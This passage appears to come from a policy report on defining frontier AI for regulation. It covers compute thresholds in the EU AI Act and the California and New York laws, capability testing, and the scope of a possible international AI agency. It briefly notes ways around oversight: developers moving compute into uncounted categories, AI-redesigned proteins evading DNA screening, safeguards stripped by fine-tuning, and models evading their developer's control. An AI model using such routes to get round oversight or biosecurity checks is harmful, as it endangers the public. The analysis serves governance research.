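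The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, counted a model as frontier only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Lawmakers then replaced these definitions with California's. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

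| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Capability | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Large developers set their own thresholds | Large developers set their own thresholds |
| Size of developer | No test | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
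| Harm | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same as California |

Two American states agreed on one definition within about six months, which shows that lawmakers can copy each other's thresholds when they want to. The EU's compute threshold still differs from theirs by a factor of ten, and its definition covers many more kinds of harm.

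### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute, C, from the model's number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens in its training data, D. Parameters include the weights the model learns, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters at a time, and for them P should be the number of active parameters. A model with 10¹² active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens needs about

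6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is twelve times the EU threshold and a fifth above the one in California and New York.

In the other common method, which is based on hardware, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At half that speed, 30,000 of them would need about 94 days to train the model above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, recommends that developers report both estimates so that regulators can look for a mismatch. It also recommends investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

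The result is less exact than the formula suggests. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations may have used anywhere from 0.84 × 10²⁶ to 1.56 × 10²⁶. That whole range is far above the European threshold, but the model could be above or below the American one.

Regulators must also decide which computation counts. The Commission includes computation used to generate private training data, even samples the developer discarded, but excludes failed experiments and safety tests. Erben and colleagues warn that such rules give developers a reason to move work into the categories that don't count.

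The laws also differ on what happens when another company trains the model further. Suppose a medical company trains a published copy of the model above on chest scans. In California, the original training counts toward the new model's total, but the company is a frontier developer only if its own training meets the law's computing threshold. In the EU, according to the European Commission, the company takes on a developer's duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the original amount, here 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Adapting a model to read scans would almost never take close to that much.

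### How well compute predicts danger

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They propose using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then using other evidence, such as tests of the model, to decide which precautions the developer must take.

Erben, Heim and colleagues list the advantages of using training compute as the filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate against the use of chips without seeing the developer's code. Compute also costs money, so universities and small companies mostly fall below the threshold without needing a special exemption. Belfield adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen it.

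Training compute predicts average performance well. In data on 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, models trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. But the researchers consider compute an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness for an agency concerned with catastrophe, because a few tasks, such as helping someone grow a dangerous virus, matter far more to it than average performance.

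In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds as governments have written them are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Hooker prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

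Hooker is right that nothing special happens at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler can accept this, since a compute threshold may be a useful filter even if it is rough. It matters more which models the threshold wrongly catches or lets through. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is still above the EU threshold although far better models now exist. Such a mistake means some extra paperwork for the developer. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and a compute threshold could easily miss one trained only on genetic sequences. That model might help design a pathogen even if its training took far less than 10²⁵ operations. It might not count as general-purpose either, since the European Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as simulating weather, however much compute was used to train them.

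### Testing abilities directly

An agency could instead ask whether a model can do specific dangerous things. Evaluators might test it on the steps of making a pathogen or breaking into a network and record how many it completes. This comes much closer to what the agency wants to know, but somebody has to decide what score is too high. California and New York leave that decision to the large developers, who must describe their own thresholds and test their models against them. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models and disagree about whether it crosses the line. That may be tolerable under a law that mainly requires transparency, but an international inspectorate would need one set of thresholds for everyone.

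A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the questions cover textbook biology, a high score shows only that the model has learned material found in textbooks. Both American laws account for this by excluding the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Evaluators therefore need to measure how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it, which may require slow and costly trials with volunteers.

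Underestimating a model's abilities is harder to detect than overestimating them. A model may fail a test and then pass it once someone gives it better tools, further training or more time to reason. A failed attempt shows only that the evaluators did not find the ability, and a well-funded criminal group might try harder than they did.

The EU's wording creates a different difficulty, because the European Commission expects the level of ability required to count among "the most advanced models" to rise. A model can therefore drop out of the class when competitors overtake it, even though it can still do everything that once worried regulators. However, a developer cannot get its model reclassified by pointing to protections it has added or plans to add. This is sensible, because a thief who copies the weights may be able to remove the protections.

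Compute works best as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators when they commit the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training, and send more details after training and again when the model is finished. The first notice would give evaluators time to prepare, and the capability tests could then correct the filter's mistakes.

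### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating mainly at the level of the company. Much of the risk comes from what a developer does across all its models, such as how it protects its secrets and how it uses unreleased systems in its own research. They suggest identifying which companies to regulate by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development.

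The proposal to regulate companies instead of models has become more attractive as the word "model" has become harder to define. Erben and colleagues note that developers update models frequently, merge them and use one to train another, so regulators struggle to say when a new model begins. Identifying a company is usually much easier. Under this approach, a company also can't escape regulation by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones.

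California and New York use the developer's size in a more limited way. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, and revenue then determines which of those developers have the heavier duties. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would avoid most of the rules, even if its model were the most capable in the world. New York's earlier test was based on spending, which is closer to what creates the risk. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an article by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue figure and narrowed the group with heavier duties.

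Spending tests have their own flaw, because chip prices fall. The example model needs about 67 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, it would cost $135 million to train, which is above the $100 million threshold in New York's first version. At $1.40 an hour, the same model would cost $94 million and fall below the threshold.

An international agency that selected developers by sales would also miss any state that trained a frontier model in its own laboratory, because a defense ministry has no revenue. Spending would be a better test, provided that the state disclosed it. The New York State Senate's law leaves out state developers because it covers only nongovernmental organizations.

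### Defining the harm

The definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York has two parts. The harm must be large, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It must also happen in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
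- The model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a diagnostic model misreads grainy images, and sixty patients die over a year in twenty hospitals. The death toll exceeds the law's threshold, but the deaths did not come from a single incident, and a wrong diagnosis is not on the law's list. The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, so the US military's lawful use of a targeting system does not count even if many people die. Yet a model that, acting on its own, stole more than $1 billion would meet the definition without injuring anyone. The theft would be a serious crime, but far less grave than the threats to humanity's survival that OpenAI's founders had in mind.

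The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale from the model to the products built on it. A widely used model that favored men in hiring could plausibly qualify. An agency that adopted this definition would have to cover a very wide range of subjects, even though it would monitor only a few models.

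Nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens, so the developer has to estimate how likely it is. A definition of harm is useful for limiting what an agency may do, for instance by excluding hiring and copyright from its remit. But inspectors can't use it to decide which data center to visit, so the agency would still need a test based on compute, capability or the developer.

### How many models are above the thresholds

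Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above the EU threshold by June 2025. That is already more developers than the five to ten companies in Belfield's plan. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, because few developers publish how they train their models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

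Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. They also forecast the number of models under a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast there is only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore cover many more models within a few years, while the number of new models meeting a relative one would stay about the same each year.

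Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to lighten the burden on local firms. Technical figures like this threshold and the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium quickly become subject to negotiation.

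### What wears the line away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that rate held, another developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁶ operations after about two months, and with less than 10²⁵ after about two and a half years. The leading companies have mostly used these gains to build better models rather than to match existing ones with less compute. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The leaders' new models therefore stay above the compute threshold, while models as capable as their older ones appear below it.

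Computation at the time of use weakens the connection further. Since OpenAI's o1, many models have been able to work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. The training total doesn't include this computation. Of two customers using the same model, the one who pays for more reasoning may get abilities that the other doesn't. The total does include the computation used to train a model to reason, which can be a substantial share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 percent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

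Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), can give a model below the EU threshold an ability of a model above it. Suppose the student has 10¹¹ parameters and learns from 10¹³ tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the example model is the teacher and generates a tenth of those tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold because the European Commission does not count the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the teacher. The student won't match the teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks it was trained for.

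The first version of New York's law covered a distilled model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause. Even the original clause would mainly have covered large companies' distillations of their own models, because the duties applied only to developers that had already spent $100 million. A small company that trained its own model on answers bought from a frontier model would have been exempt.

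The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the leading models. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. If open-weight developers catch up that quickly, hospitals, power companies and health authorities have much less time to prepare for a dangerous ability. Based on falling costs alone, an agency watching the first developers could have expected a few years' warning. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem in the preamble to SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require another law.

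### Redrawing the line

More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Erben and colleagues point out that there are also reasons to raise it, since regulators can examine only so many models and society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once alarming. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that size.

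A relative threshold would keep the agency's workload manageable, but it could exempt some very capable models. Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is possible by 2030, which would put the threshold at 2 × 10²⁸. If training efficiency doubled every eight months, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations in 2030 would perform like one trained with 6.4 × 10²⁸ in 2026. The 2030 model would be exempt even though it would be far more capable than the example model, which is above the thresholds in all three laws.

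Whether a moving threshold is acceptable depends on the agency's purpose. If its job is to find out what new abilities are coming and warn governments, it needs to see only the leading models, and a moving threshold identifies those quite well. It would work less well for an agency meant to stop anyone from having a model that can help make a pathogen. The dangerous level of ability stays roughly the same, but the computing power needed to reach it halves about every eight months, so more developers reach it every year. The IAEA does not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way. An AI agency trying to prevent such access would start with a dozen companies and might end up responsible for thousands of developers, many of whom it could not identify.

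Even an agency that only gave warnings would have to redraw its threshold quickly. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides. The department has to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and must do so when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had been asking for one since at least the previous summer.

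A treaty organization with more than a hundred members would probably be slower if they had to vote on each change. Instead of a fixed number, its founders could avoid the delay by writing a formula into the statute, such as a tenth of the largest training run in the past year, and letting the staff publish the result. The staff would then need the developer to tell them how large that run was.

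## Whether a narrow agency would stay narrow

If states agreed on a threshold and founded an agency for catastrophic risk from frontier models, they would then have to keep it to that job. Its work would overlap with existing treaties on weapons and crime, and its controls on chips and training would affect almost everyone who later uses AI. Its members might also ask it to provide technology or deal with new dangers.

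### Strong and weak neighbors

Many of the catastrophes the founders worry about are chemical, biological or cyber attacks. States already have treaties on all three, but the institutions that support them differ greatly in strength.

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, is the strongest. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. It has also begun to work on AI. Its scientific advisers formed a working group on the subject after a conference in Morocco in October 2024, according to a note from the OPCW (2025). The group studied signs of misuse, among other questions, according to slides from the OPCW (2026), and its conclusions appear in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

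An AI agency and the OPCW could divide the work fairly easily. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers took a drug-discovery model and reversed its objective, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours they had tens of thousands of candidates. An AI agency could test whether a frontier model can also generate such candidates, but it would need the OPCW's chemists to judge which ones were dangerous. If a state made one, the OPCW would inspect.

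The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the weapons but has no such organization and no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, describes the latest attempt. The chair opened the August session by mentioning viruses not found in nature that scientists had designed with AI. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. They need consensus on all of it, and Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. The last session is due to run from December 7 to 11, 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will produce a body for scientific advice and more talks about verification, but no inspectorate.

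Cybercrime treaties, such as the Council of Europe's 2001 convention, require states to outlaw breaking into computers and to help each other collect evidence. They don't make anyone responsible for testing AI models that find security flaws.

An AI agency would be most likely to expand into biology, where it would have the least competition. A strong international body can object if an AI agency enters its field, and can also do the work itself, but a weak one can do neither. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the AI agency would, so a government alarmed about AI-designed viruses would probably ask the AI agency to act.

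### From a model test to an outbreak

Suppose the agency's evaluators test an unreleased model and suspect that it could help someone with basic training make a dangerous virus. They would first have to decide how much weight to give their results. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in one test correctly answered 43.8 percent of questions about virology problems, while virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own specialties. In another study, which used tasks that could be done at a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But when 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. Later models may help more, but only another slow trial would show whether they do. To run one, the agency would need a laboratory and a national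 regulator's approval.

The table adapts a list of responsibilities by Chan and colleagues to this case.

| Step | Who would own it | What the owner would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The AI agency and the developer | An agreed score that counts as too dangerous |
| Controlling access | The developer and cloud companies | Any control once the weights are public |
| Screening DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Knowledge of orders placed elsewhere |
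| Supervising laboratory work | The laboratory and its national regulator | Knowledge of what the model advised |
| Investigating a suspected attack | National police and UN investigators | A standing international inspectorate |
| Responding to an outbreak | National health agencies and WHO | Records of how people used the model |

Someone who gets around the developer's safeguards on a released model still needs physical material, so the companies that make DNA to order are an important checkpoint. Their software compares orders with lists of known dangerous sequences. Researchers have shown that AI tools can redesign harmful proteins so that the software does not recognize them, although improved software caught many more. Customers can also split an order among several companies, and a laboratory with its own desktop synthesizer may not need a company.

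No binding international system verifies that DNA companies screen their orders. In April 2026, participants in the International Dialogue on AI Safety in London recommended that states coordinate screening (*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, 2026). An AI agency would have useful information for that work because it would know which models could defeat the screening software, but it would have no authority over DNA companies.

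The next checkpoint is the laboratory, where work is increasingly automated. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues recommend that a person approve each step that affects safety. A biosafety regulator can require this without knowing much about frontier models, but it would be better prepared if someone told it what the newest ones can do.

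If people fell ill, their country's health agency would lead the response. The International Health Regulations, a binding WHO instrument, require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Doctors could begin treatment without knowing whether AI had played a part. Investigators would want to know, but the evidence might be in the developer's records of what customers asked, which WHO has no right to see. Even if the AI agency had predicted this misuse, it might learn of the outbreak from the news.

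The attacker might also have used a small model trained on genetic sequences. An analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. Safeguards on such models can be fragile. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further on 110 such viruses. These models mostly fall outside a mandate for frontier general-purpose AI.

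After an attack, governments would ask why the agency had not covered the small model, the DNA orders or the laboratory robot. They would have good reason to add each of them, and an agency that took on all three would have become a biosecurity agency.

### How a single ban reaches almost everything

A narrow aim can also require wide powers from the start. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the treaty one example of such an agreement, and the drafters describe the treaty's numbers as guesses.

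| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and only approved methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

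Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. To enforce the limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a facility open to inspection. The treaty's technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data center. Members would also need its permission to sell ordinary advanced chips, including processors for phones and laptops, to countries outside the agreement.

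Clusters of 16 chips or fewer could stay outside the system because they are slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, someone starting two years from now could use the same 16 chips to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, and would need only about 81 days. To keep the training time at two years, the agency would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to fewer than two. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

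They would therefore stop the training methods from improving. States would restrict research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered computers, and on designing or making better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. If a country inside or outside the agreement began building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers.

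These rules would affect people with no interest in superintelligence. A medical company that adapted a published model to chest scans could work freely below 10²² operations. Above that, it would have to give the technical body supervised access to its code and training data, including patients' scans. It would also have to wait for inspectors from two governments to approve the work in writing. The technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but then officials whose task is to prevent superintelligence would decide which medical projects to exempt.

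The rules would also cover armed forces. The certification plan by Trager and colleagues leaves out military AI, but Scher and colleagues include military data centers. A data center that trains a targeting system can also train a general-purpose model, so an exemption would leave a large gap. They would allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites and more automated monitoring. The agency would not regulate how an army used its drones, but it would still affect which models the army could build, even if the separate talks on autonomous weapons remained deadlocked.

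Some narrow agencies might not need such powers. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to close every route to superintelligence because they believe that a single one anywhere could end humanity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. An agency that tested frontier models and warned governments could likewise be worth having even if it missed a secret project, and its powers could be much smaller because it would promise less.

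Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and the concentration of computing, but they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. They also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and expect its contents to be split among several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons.

### Technology in return for inspection

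Members may also enlarge an agency deliberately. States that gain little from inspections tend to ask for something else in return, as the theory of issue linkage predicts. Article X of the BWC obliges members to cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), each state decides for itself what this requires, because the treaty has no institution to settle it.

Linking control to technology has made agreement harder in the Geneva talks, where states are negotiating a body for scientific advice and a mechanism for technical cooperation as a pair. Delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. The hardest disputes concern exports. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge export license refusals, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a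 different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of cooperation, so states would not have to balance one mechanism against the other.

Governments would want even more from an AI agency, because chips and models are useful throughout an economy. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let members buy AI chips and generally bar sales to other countries, which gives countries a reason to join. Poorer members would also want help using the chips, and providing it would draw the agency into development work. The OPCW has faced a milder form of this pressure. Participants at its conference in Morocco discussed the risks of AI and also stressed that AI's benefits should reach every region.

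The agency's scope could also grow in response to new dangers. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits or extend the research restrictions if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and it could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. A small country that agreed to rules on frontier training might later be bound by rules on university research that it had never accepted.

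The agency's purpose could grow along with its powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might keep the ban in place until they had also dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. An agency that had to report on those conditions would need to study labor markets and politics.

An agency can reasonably take on new work within its field. ICAO took on hijacking after its members asked it to, and it remained an aviation agency. An AI agency could start testing for a new kind of dangerous ability without taking over anyone else's work. Its founders have more reason to worry about additions that most members never approved, or that turn a testing body into a regulator of laboratories and hospitals.

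### Three ways to hold the line

One reply is that the agency could oversee the model itself and leave its use to others. In the biological case, it would test the model and report the results, while DNA companies, laboratories and health agencies continued their own work. This division would stop most expansion into medicine, hiring and farming, but the boundary between a model and its use is less clear than it sounds. Chan and colleagues point out that a model connected to databases and laboratory software can do more than the same model alone, sometimes including things its own safeguards would otherwise prevent. Customers often make those connections after the developer has sold the model.

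The agency should therefore test a model with the best tools a customer could plausibly add, without claiming authority over what each customer builds. A hospital that connected the model to its records would still answer to its medical regulator, but it would need a way to tell the agency about any ability the tests had missed. Small biological models would remain outside the agency's authority unless the founders wrote a separate rule for them based on what they can do.

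A second safeguard is a statute that lists the agency's functions, since the principle of speciality limits an organization to the powers its founders gave it. Such a list restrains growth only if it is short and hard to extend. An agency with a detailed list can still be large, since the list from Scher and colleagues includes monitoring factories and interviewing scientists.

A modified thirty-day rule could help here. The agency's head might be allowed to tighten an existing numerical limit in an emergency, but not to add a new type of research, and the change would lapse unless a majority of all the members confirmed it. The United States and China would probably want a veto as well, but the smaller members would at least have a vote.

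Third, the agency could make cooperation agreements with agencies in related fields, as the IAEA did with WHO. An agreement would be fairly simple with the OPCW, which has a secretariat, laboratories and inspectors. The two agencies could decide in advance which of them tests a model's chemical knowledge and which visits a suspected plant. An agreement with WHO could cover warnings and outbreaks but not the investigation of a weapon.

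For biological weapons, the AI agency would have almost no counterpart to sign an agreement with. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit, which serves its meetings and cannot carry out inspections. In August 2026, that unit and UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, held two discussions partly about a permanent body for scientific advice. If states create one, the AI agency could send it findings about models, and the body's biologists could interpret them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar role for national AI safety institutes, which would turn sensitive discoveries into guidance without publishing the details. Both arrangements would help experts share information, but neither would create a body with the power to inspect.

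### Failures that cross the boundaries

Even if every organization kept to its own work, their combined response could be poor. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, examines the policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The policies contain clear triggers for stricter safeguards, but these are internal to each company and sorted by type of hazard. Mengesha finds no agreed way to pass on a warning when a failure crosses from one type of hazard to another, and no common knowledge of how other companies would react.

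One of Mengesha's examples is a cyberattack that disables safety measures in a biological laboratory. A cybersecurity team may see a damaged network and call the police, while a biosafety official may see a broken ventilation system and call an engineer. The developer may learn that its model planned the break-in but not that the target held viruses. All of them could follow their own rules without anyone warning the nearest hospital.

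Mengesha proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would compare the plans, look for gaps and organize exercises. The scenarios could be widely available, while the plans stayed confidential.

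In the biological case, the AI agency might promise to inform DNA companies within a day if a model learned to defeat their screening. The developer might promise to preserve its records if WHO announced a suspicious outbreak. Reviewers might then notice that no one had promised to ask the developer for those records. Filling that gap would require a contact number and a legal basis for sharing records, which is far less than a new power to inspect laboratories.

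Mengesha bases the case for the registry on experience in nuclear safety, public health and essential services, and nobody has yet tested it for AI. One piece of supporting evidence comes from experimental games modeled on climate change. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they would all have gained from cooperating. The comparison is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly which AI abilities would be catastrophic. But organizations would learn from a registry only what the others intend to do, and would still be just as uncertain about the threshold.

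Another weakness is that an organization can file an impressive plan it cannot carry out, and others may then rely on it. Mengesha also considers worldwide coordination unrealistic for now and would begin within countries, between allies or in single industries, but a virus could easily spread to a country outside those arrangements.

The registry could lead to a larger mandate. Mengesha warns that officials might choose scenarios that expand their jurisdiction, and an AI agency that wrote the scenarios could easily include a role for itself in every one. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose them instead. The agency could then file its plan on the same terms as the DNA companies and the hospitals.

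## What the AI bodies that now exist show

Most arguments about a single AI agency concern a hypothetical organization, but governments have set up several bodies specifically for AI since 2024. For each one, they had to decide how much of AI it would cover and what it could require anyone to do.

| Body | What it covers | What it can do | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | All civilian AI | Train people, match buyers with suppliers, help align rules and standards | No company |
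| UN scientific panel | Non-military AI | Assess research and publish reports | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | Non-military AI | Bring governments and others together to talk | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | Mainly general-purpose models | Demand information, test models, restrict sales, seek fines | Developers that supply models in the EU |
| National authorities in the EU | Most uses of AI that the AI Act regulates | Inspect products, order them off the market, fine companies | Companies that sell or use AI in their country |

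The three global bodies cover broad subjects and have almost no power over developers. The EU combined broad coverage with strong powers but divided the work among many authorities.

### What WAICO may do

On July 16, 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a year after China proposed it, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization". It has a treaty, member states and a Council that can decide by majority, so it should meet the International Law Commission's definition of an international organization once the treaty is in force. To become a UN specialized agency,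 it would also need an agreement with ECOSOC.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all, to create fair conditions for developing it, to narrow the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't, and to address its risks together. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists what it should do:

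- run a platform that matches members' needs with what other members can supply
- help members build the capacity to develop and use AI
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source AI
- promote global governance in step with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organizations

The list is broad enough to cover the chest-scan tool, the bank's hiring program and the frontier model they are built on, but it leaves out the army's targeting system. None of the listed functions allows WAICO to inspect a developer, license a model or punish a breach.

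Magliveras suggests that WAICO might still produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That would be hard to justify as an implied power, because WAICO can help its members align their rules by persuading them. Members could sign a separate protocol with stricter duties, as Huang recommends in arguing for a comprehensive organization, but each state could refuse it.

The voting rules suit an organization with few powers. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26. If only 26 members voted, 18 votes would be enough, which is fewer than half of the membership. Magliveras describes no reserved seats for leading states like those on the IAEA's board. A country with leading developers might accept being outvoted on a training program,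 but it would be far less willing to let 18 other governments halt its companies' work.

WAICO's funding also suits an organization that helps countries find technology, but it would suit an inspectorate less well. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may consider how developed each country is. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and, with the Council's approval, accept contributions from companies and individuals, as long as these don't distort its purposes. An inspectorate that took money from developers would struggle to convince others that it was independent.

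### Who has joined

Any state can apply to join WAICO. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country.

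WAICO has 38 founding members, the Chinese foreign ministry said on November 9, Xinhua reported that day. They have signed the agreement, but it takes effect only after three states ratify it. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature approved ratification on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), but three days later the ministry's spokesman still described WAICO as an organization in preparation.

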